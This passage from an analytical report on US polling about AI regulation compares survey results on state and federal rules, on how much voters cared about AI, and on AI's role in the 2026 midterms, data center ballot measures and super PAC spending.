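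The two polls' results on who should regulate AI in the long run therefore differ less than their sponsors' positions on what should happen in the meantime. Barring state laws before Congress has written its own is unpopular in both parties. It is less clear what voters would think of a federal law that replaced state rules with weaker ones. The AI Policy Institute's middle option mentioned federal legislation without specifying how strong it would be, so people who chose it may have expected Congress to match or exceed the state rules.

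In the May Fox News poll, 39% thought state governments should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, fewer than the 51% who thought so of the federal government and the 54% who thought so of the technology industry.

### AI among voters' priorities

Few likely voters named AI as the country's biggest problem in July 2026. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a July 9–13 survey in which 1,004 likely voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues from a list. AI was the first choice of 2% and the second choice of another 2%, while 45% chose the cost of living as one of their top two issues and 30% chose political corruption.

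Marquette Law School (2026) asked 1,076 adults a similar question on July 22–29. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 35%, followed by the economy with 15% and the war with Iran with 10%. AI was not on the list, so this poll can't show where it would have ranked. When asked about AI directly, 70% of the same respondents called its development a bad thing for society.

Puck's 4% probably understates how much AI matters to voters. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might choose "jobs and the economy", and someone who blames data centers for a high electricity bill might choose the cost of living. But people who wanted safety tests for their own sake had little reason to choose either of those answers, and very few of them chose AI.

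Many voters also had not yet connected AI with the politicians responsible for it. In Puck's survey, 22% were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 3% were unsure about his handling of the economy, immigration or foreign policy.

Questions that mention AI produce much higher figures. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on September 29, reports that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. That preference assumes everything else is equal, so it doesn't show how many people would abandon an otherwise appealing candidate over AI. The answers to Puck's question suggest that few would have done so in July.

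### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI played a role but did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology.

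NBC's exit poll suggests a larger role for AI. Gage reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is far above the 4% in Puck's survey, but the questions differed. Puck's respondents could pick only two issues, while NBC's could call any number of issues major. NBC also combined AI with data centers, which affect electricity prices and neighborhoods. Some of the difference may still be real, since AI companies suffered several security breaches after Puck's interviews and candidates of both parties campaigned against AI expansion.

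The September polls do not show that voters clearly preferred Democrats on AI, as they should have if the issue had won the party the election. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead on the issue in a New York Times/Siena poll that contained no other good news for Republicans. Later that month, AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. But Quinnipiac's polling analyst listed AI among the issues on which independents sided with Democrats. Because these results are mixed, Hashim's account explains the national result more convincingly.

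AI clearly affected votes on local data centers. Gage counts 41 ballot measures in 10 states, 40 of which went against the industry. These votes are weak evidence about safety rules, because people were voting on buildings that could raise their bills and change their surroundings. They do show that opposition to part of the AI industry can carry over to a real vote when the effects are local, but the three rules Verasight asked about have not been tested this way.

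Campaign spending is also an unreliable guide to whether views on AI affect votes. AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. About $44.4 million came from groups that favored tighter control of AI and $27.9 million from groups that favored lighter regulation. Two of the groups critical of the industry targeted 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. But such groups often choose opponents who are already vulnerable, and the effect of their money can't be separated from the national swing using these results.

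The election may matter more for its effect on what Congress does next than as a sign of what voters think about AI. Hashim thinks strong federal legislation is now much more likely. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also thinks regulation could increase but notes that Trump can still veto any bill. Trump has so far preferred voluntary commitments, such as the September accord with AI companies.

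On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Even if they won that many seats and all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Verasight found that 87% of Republicans support independent review, which suggests that those members would face little objection from their voters to the rule itself. But they would still have to defy Trump over an issue that few voters had ranked among their top two.
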